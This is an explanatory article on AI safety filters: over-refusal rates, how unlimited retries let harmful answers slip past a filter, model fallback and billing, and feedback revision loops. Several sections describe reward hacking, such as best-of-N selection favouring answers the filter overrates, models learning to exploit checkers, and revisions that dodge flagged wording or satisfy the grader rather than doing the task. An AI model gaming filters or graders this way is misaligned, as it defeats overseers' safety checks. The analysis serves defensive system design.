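Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. To measure this, Anthropic switched off its production filters and gave each model harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table also shows the share of harmful prompts that led to answers judged harmful. On Claude.ai, the model is given a system prompt before the conversation, a set of standing instructions that includes advice on safety.

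| Model | Harmless prompts refused, no system prompt | Harmless prompts refused, Claude.ai | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |

Without filters, Fable 5 refused almost none of these prompts. The filters therefore seem to have caused most of the complaints at launch, although this test covered a different mix of subjects.

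A model trained to avoid harmful answers has no threshold to adjust, but a system prompt can roughly substitute for one. For Fable 5.1, the Claude.ai system prompt cut harmful answers from 5.33% to 0.47% and raised refusals of harmless prompts from zero to 0.34%. Models that refuse more harmless prompts don't always give fewer harmful answers. On Claude.ai, Sonnet 5 refused the most harmless prompts but gave more harmful answers than either version of Fable.

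Every prompt in this test was about a sensitive subject, so the 0.34% isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's production filters refuse. If 1 in 20 ordinary requests is like these prompts and the model refuses no other harmless requests, the harmless requests it refuses would make up 0.017% of all requests.

Benchmarks designed to provoke refusals produce much higher rates, such as the 11% to 35% that Chawla and colleagues measured on OR-Bench-Hard. On Anthropic's test, several models score so close to zero that their scores are hardly useful for comparing them.

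Refusal rates also don't capture weakened answers. A model trained to give safe completions may answer a chemist's legitimate question in general terms and leave out the detail the chemist needs. A refusal test counts this as an answer. The chemist can at least ask a follow-up if the answer indicates that something was left out. To measure the loss, testers have to judge how helpful the answers are, as OpenAI did when it compared safe completions with refusal training.

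## When the filter keeps rejecting what the model writes

When the filter blocks an answer, a second attempt sometimes passes, but for certain prompts every new answer fails too. The service can then keep trying, pass the request to another model, ask for a rewrite, or refuse. Each new attempt adds to the risk that the filter will miss something harmful, even though it checks every answer.

### Why a new attempt often fails the same way

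A model tends to give the same kind of answer each time it gets the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). A judge model labeled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of prompts got the same label all 20 times. At the highest temperature, only 13% to 24% of prompts changed label across five seeds.

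These figures probably overstate how often a retry would fail, because much of the consistency comes from prompts the models always refused. The labels varied more on prompts the models were more willing to help with. For requests involving copyright, 46% of answers gave full help, and on 89% of the copyright prompts no label applied to 16 or more of the 20 answers. Retrying is therefore most likely to work on borderline requests.

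A model fails on some prompts almost every time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 128 math problems at an average rate of 27% per try. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. Ten tries actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same ones.

Changing the prompt may help more than sampling again from the same one. According to *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this finding in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. In their test of 15 models, 80.5% of answers compared time to a river, but the rest included many other comparisons. Different prompts also made the answers more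 varied.

A block can also recur because the text that caused it is still in the conversation. If the prompt itself triggers the filter, generating another answer won't help. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or reword the turn that triggered a refusal, or clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the filters on those models also check memory, search results and files. A user can therefore trigger a block with text they never typed, and may not know what to change.

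### How retries let more harm through

Suppose that for one prompt, 90% of the model's answers are harmful. The filter misses 5% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 1% of safe ones. (These numbers are invented.) If *h* is the harmful share, *m* the miss rate and *b* the false positive rate, each attempt has three possible outcomes:

- A harmful answer passes, with probability *h* × *m* = 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%.
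- A safe answer passes, with probability (1 − *h*) × (1 − *b*) = 0.1 × 0.99 = 9.9%.
- The filter rejects the answer, with probability 85.6%.

A service that tries once and then refuses delivers harm 4.5% of the time. A service that retries without limit always ends with one of the first two outcomes, so its chance of delivering harm is

*h* × *m* ÷ (*h* × *m* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *b*)) = 0.045 ÷ 0.144 ≈ 31%.

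The model needs about 7 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.144) to get an answer past the filter. With a limit of *R* attempts, the chance of harm is 31% × (1 − 0.856^*R*).

| Limit on attempts | Harmful answer delivered | Safe answer delivered | No answer | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 9.9% | 85.6% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 8.4% | 18.4% | 73.3% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 11.6% | 25.6% | 62.7% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 16.9% | 37.2% | 46.0% | 3.8 |
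| 10 | 24.6% | 54.2% | 21.1% | 5.5 |
| None | 31.3% | 68.8% | 0% | 6.9 |

Iyengar proves the same formula for the chance of returning a correct answer. That chance can never exceed the share of accepted answers that are correct, no matter how many attempts the system makes.

The filter in this example catches 95% of harmful answers, but nearly every answer it checks for this prompt is harmful, so many of the answers that pass are harmful too. To keep the unlimited loop's chance of harm at 1%, the filter could miss only about 0.11% of harmful answers, 1/45 of the 5% it misses now.

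### When to stop and refuse

For any one prompt, an answer that passes the filter on the tenth attempt is no more likely to be harmful than one that passes on the first. If the operator knew what share of the model's answers to a prompt would be harmful, it could decide at the start whether the prompt was worth answering. In practice the operator doesn't know this share, but each rejection makes it more likely that the share is high.

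Suppose 1% of prompts are like the one above, while the model answers the other 99% harmfully only 0.1% of the time. With the same filter, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Attempt | Chance that the prompt is a hard one | Harmful share of answers that pass on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 44% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 98% | 28% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 31% |

After one rejection, the prompt is more likely to be an ordinary one that triggered a false alarm than a hard one, but after two rejections it is almost certainly hard.

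How many times the service should retry depends on how bad a harmful answer is. If a harmful answer does *C* times as much damage as a safe answer does good, an answer is worth releasing only when its chance of being harmful is below 1 ÷ (1 + *C*). For *C* = 10, the limit is 9%, so the service should retry once and then refuse. For *C* = 100, the limit is 1%, so it should refuse after the first block. Retrying therefore suits a filter that blocks insults much better than one that blocks weapons instructions.

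The table assumes that false alarms are independent. A filter that wrongly rejects one answer to a harmless question will often wrongly reject the next, so even the first retry may help less than the table shows.

Researchers have found the same pattern in programming and mathematics, where they can check which answers are correct. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then checked that program with a much more thorough set. When wrong programs were penalized, the best limit was often five attempts or fewer, even with free compute. With a high enough penalty, the best limit for a weak model was zero attempts.

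In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts rechecked mathematical answers that an automatic checker had accepted. They found errors in 28% of the answers to problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models flagged errors in only 24% and 13% of that last group, so an operator who relied on a model to audit the filter could badly underestimate how many accepted answers are wrong.

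Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. On another mathematics benchmark, Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges, so a majority vote would have accepted them too.

### Optimizing against the filter

Choosing the highest-scoring answer can favour answers that the filter overrates, as Wachi and colleagues found with best-of-N. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that control robots. As N grew, the system increasingly chose actions whose predicted safety and task scores were too optimistic. Choosing at random among several high-scoring actions helped only modestly.

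*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a threshold beyond which stronger optimization distorts the output without improving its true quality. Guided generation, which tilts a model's probabilities towards high-scoring answers, can optimize past this threshold just as best-of-N can. To find the threshold, an operator needs some answers whose true quality is known. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes using such answers to check whether higher-ranked ones really are better, and limiting N if they aren't.

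Training can make the problem permanent. If a developer trains a model on answers that passed a filter, the model also learns from the harmful ones the filter missed. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained this way may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses.

Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on selected answers to mathematics problems. Choosing from 16 attempts per problem instead of two gave them three times as many training examples, but the model's average test score was slightly lower, at 20.7 instead of 21.7. Correcting failed attempts instead of searching for rare successes gave a score of 22.2. These differences are small, but the extra examples didn't help.

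A developer therefore needs to measure the result with a separate check that was not used in training or selection. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed their own findings if they had used the basic tests for both selection and measurement.

### Anthropic's fallback protocol

Anthropic has published the most detailed public account of what happens after a block. Its *Refusals and fallback* advises retrying a refused request on a different model, because the same model will usually refuse it again.

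Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's apps, but developers using its programming interface (API) have to turn it on. They can let Anthropic choose a model for each type of request or list up to three of their own, which the service tries in order. Each model they list must be one Anthropic permits as a fallback. For Fable 5.1, only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are permitted, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. If every model declines, the user gets the last model's refusal. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, have no recommended fallback.

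Switching to a less capable model may work when the first model's filter would block a request on every retry. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, and a less capable model can have a more permissive filter because its answers would be less useful to an attacker.

The added wait depends on when the filter blocks an attempt. If it does so before any output, the user waits for both the blocked attempt and the start of the next one. In the earlier invented example, where the first token takes 0.4 seconds, a block after 0.3 seconds would delay the first text to 0.7 seconds.

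If the block comes partway through a streamed answer, the text already on the screen stays there and the fallback model continues from it. If the answer isn't being streamed, the service drops the partial text and the fallback model starts again. Suppose the block comes 4.4 seconds in, after 200 of 500 tokens, and both models write at the same speed. The streamed answer would finish after about 10.8 seconds and the restarted one after about 14.8.

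Continuing is faster, but the fallback model builds on text from an answer that a filter has just stopped. It receives only the visible text, not the first model's reasoning.

After a fallback, the service sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that answered, for about an hour. This avoids repeating attempts that would probably fail. In a ten-turn conversation, it could mean one declined attempt instead of ten. But harmless follow-up questions also go to the less capable model. In the apps, a user can switch back to Fable, but Anthropic warns that this may trigger another block if the original request is still in the conversation.

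### Who pays for a blocked attempt

At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, a block before any output was free. By September, Anthropic had started charging for some of them:

| When the block comes | Type of request | Charge for the blocked attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | cybersecurity, general harms | none |
| Before any output | biology, building frontier language models, extracting reasoning | the prompt, at the normal rate |
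| During the answer | any | the prompt and the text already written |

The customer also pays for the fallback model's answer. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. If blocks were free, an attacker could try thousands of variations of a prompt and pay only for those that got through.

The charges apply to the types of request where Anthropic measures few false positives. But Anthropic notes that beneficial work in the life sciences can also trigger a biology block, so a virologist with a legitimate question may pay for both the block and the fallback answer.

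Switching models also loses the key-value cache, because each model needs its own. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) gives the price of reading cached text as 10% of the normal input price, and the price of writing it to a new cache as 125% or 200%, depending on how long the cache lasts. Continuing a 100,000-token conversation on the same model would therefore cost the same as 10,000 ordinary input tokens, while moving it to another model would cost the same as 125,000 or 200,000.

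Anthropic refunds this difference through a fallback credit, which its own fallback system applies automatically. Developers who write their own retry code receive a token that they must send with the same prompt within five minutes. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes nearly the same rules for Amazon's cloud service. The credit isn't available after refusals from Claude Haiku 5.5 or in batch jobs. It changes only the bill, since the fallback model still has to process the whole conversation.

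### Why fallbacks turn into refusals under load

Every attempt counts towards the rate limit of the model that ran it, even if the filter declined it. If the fallback model has reached its limit or is overloaded, the service returns the first model's refusal without waiting, along with the name of a model that the developer can try directly. Anthropic therefore warns that without enough capacity on the fallback model, "fallbacks degrade to refusals under load".

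The hour-long memory makes it easy to underestimate how much capacity the fallback model needs. Suppose 20 conversations a minute fall back, and each continues for nine more turns within the hour. Once traffic settles, the fallback model receives 200 requests a minute instead of 20. If it could handle only 100 a minute, it would run out of capacity, and newly blocked requests would be refused.

These refusals are easy to miss because the API returns them as successful responses instead of errors. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and successful fallbacks separately and raising an alert when the gap between them grows. A developer also has to turn on fallback for every request, including those from an agent's subagents.

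An unnoticed refusal can also distort test results. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool Inspect, warns that a refused task usually scores zero, just as a failed one does. One of Inspect's standard agents retries up to three times after a refusal, while another retries only if the tester sets a limit. Testers can also have Inspect report a refusal as an error.

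### Asking the model to rewrite its answer

A service can also tell the model why the filter rejected its answer and ask for a revision. For example, *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a medical chatbot whose answers go through two checks, one for clinical safety and one for made-up facts. If an answer fails either check, the system sends both checkers' comments back to the model, which might replace "take aspirin for your headache" with more cautious advice. After three failed revisions, the chatbot refuses to answer and suggests seeing a health professional.

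*RAIL Guard* (2026) can pass the criticism to a separate safety-tuned model for rewriting. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that revises an agent's instructions. The system makes up to three attempts for each kind of failed check, then restores the last working version. The paper warns that such a loop can end up satisfying the grader instead of doing the task.

In the retry formula, a good revision lowers the harmful share *h*, but a superficial one can raise the miss rate *m*. Suppose feedback lowers *h* from 90% to 50%. If *m* stays at 5%, the share of passing answers that are harmful falls from 31% to 4.8%. But if the model mostly learns to avoid wording that the filter recognizes, and *m* rises to 30%, that share falls only to 23%.

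*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to tell a model why its tool call was blocked. It tested five Qwen models as customer-service agents while a program blocked any tool call that broke a formal policy. Some agents were told only that the call had not run, while others also learned which rule they had broken and got a hint.

| | Block only | Block with explanation |
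|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked actions later completed correctly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The explanation reduced repeated attempts, but agents still completed only about one blocked action in eleven. Some of the other blocked actions had no permitted version, so giving up on them was correct. The difference in completed tasks could be due to chance.

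Software can sometimes correct a blocked call itself. Of the blocked calls, 252 had a wrong value, such as the wrong payment method for a refund. Sankar and colleagues later ran a program that searched for a permitted change to each of these calls and found one for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so the test doesn't show whether the corrections would have helped them complete more tasks.

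Revisions can fail even when the feedback is exact. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with exact rules, such as a required word count, and allowed up to eight revisions. After each draft, a program listed every remaining error. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best models can follow precise corrections almost perfectly, but a safety filter's objections are rarely as precise as a word count.

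Depending on the type of rule, 79% to 90% of failed attempts included a draft that exactly repeated an earlier one. Among word-count tasks still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later. With the earlier drafts and feedback deleted, Llama 3.1 8B was 42 percentage points more likely to stop repeating itself at the next step, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 22%.

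A repeated reply is therefore a good reason to stop retrying early. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a guide to combining language models with fixed rules, recommends limiting the number of tries and also stopping when a reply repeats.

A new draft can also differ from the last without fixing the problem. In an example from *Seq@K* (2026), GPT-5.2 answered an off-topic question that it should have declined. When told about the mistake, it still answered the question in every revision and changed only its recommendation for how to earn money. Revisions in the same study sometimes broke requirements that an earlier draft had met, so a service has to repeat every check on each revision, not just the one that failed.

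### How the same conflict appears in steering

Steering produces no rejected answers to count, so a conflict between the model's usual output and the safety rule shows up in the text itself. A strict grammar can lead the model into a dead end, and strong guidance or activation steering can make it choose tokens to which it would normally assign very low probability. The model then has to continue from text it would rarely have written, and the answer can become repetitive or incoherent.

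Steered text can read smoothly and still be harmful. If a model is steered exactly towards answers that the filter would pass, it produces the same distribution of answers as a loop that retries without limit until one passes. In the earlier example, 31% of those answers would be harmful. The loop needs about seven attempts per answer, but the steered model needs only one, so there are no rejections to warn the operator.

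Steering one token at a time can have the same weakness. The selective method of Einbinder and colleagues considers up to 40 candidates for each token. If all 40 candidates led to harm and the safety estimate had an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing each one, there would be an 87% chance that at least one passed.

Guidance can avoid some of this by estimating, before the model writes anything, the chance that an answer will pass. In the example, an accurate estimate would be 14.4%, so a service that required at least 50% would refuse immediately. A rejection loop can detect a low chance of passing only from failed attempts. But the estimate has to come from a learned model, which may be least reliable on the unusual prompts where the decision matters most.
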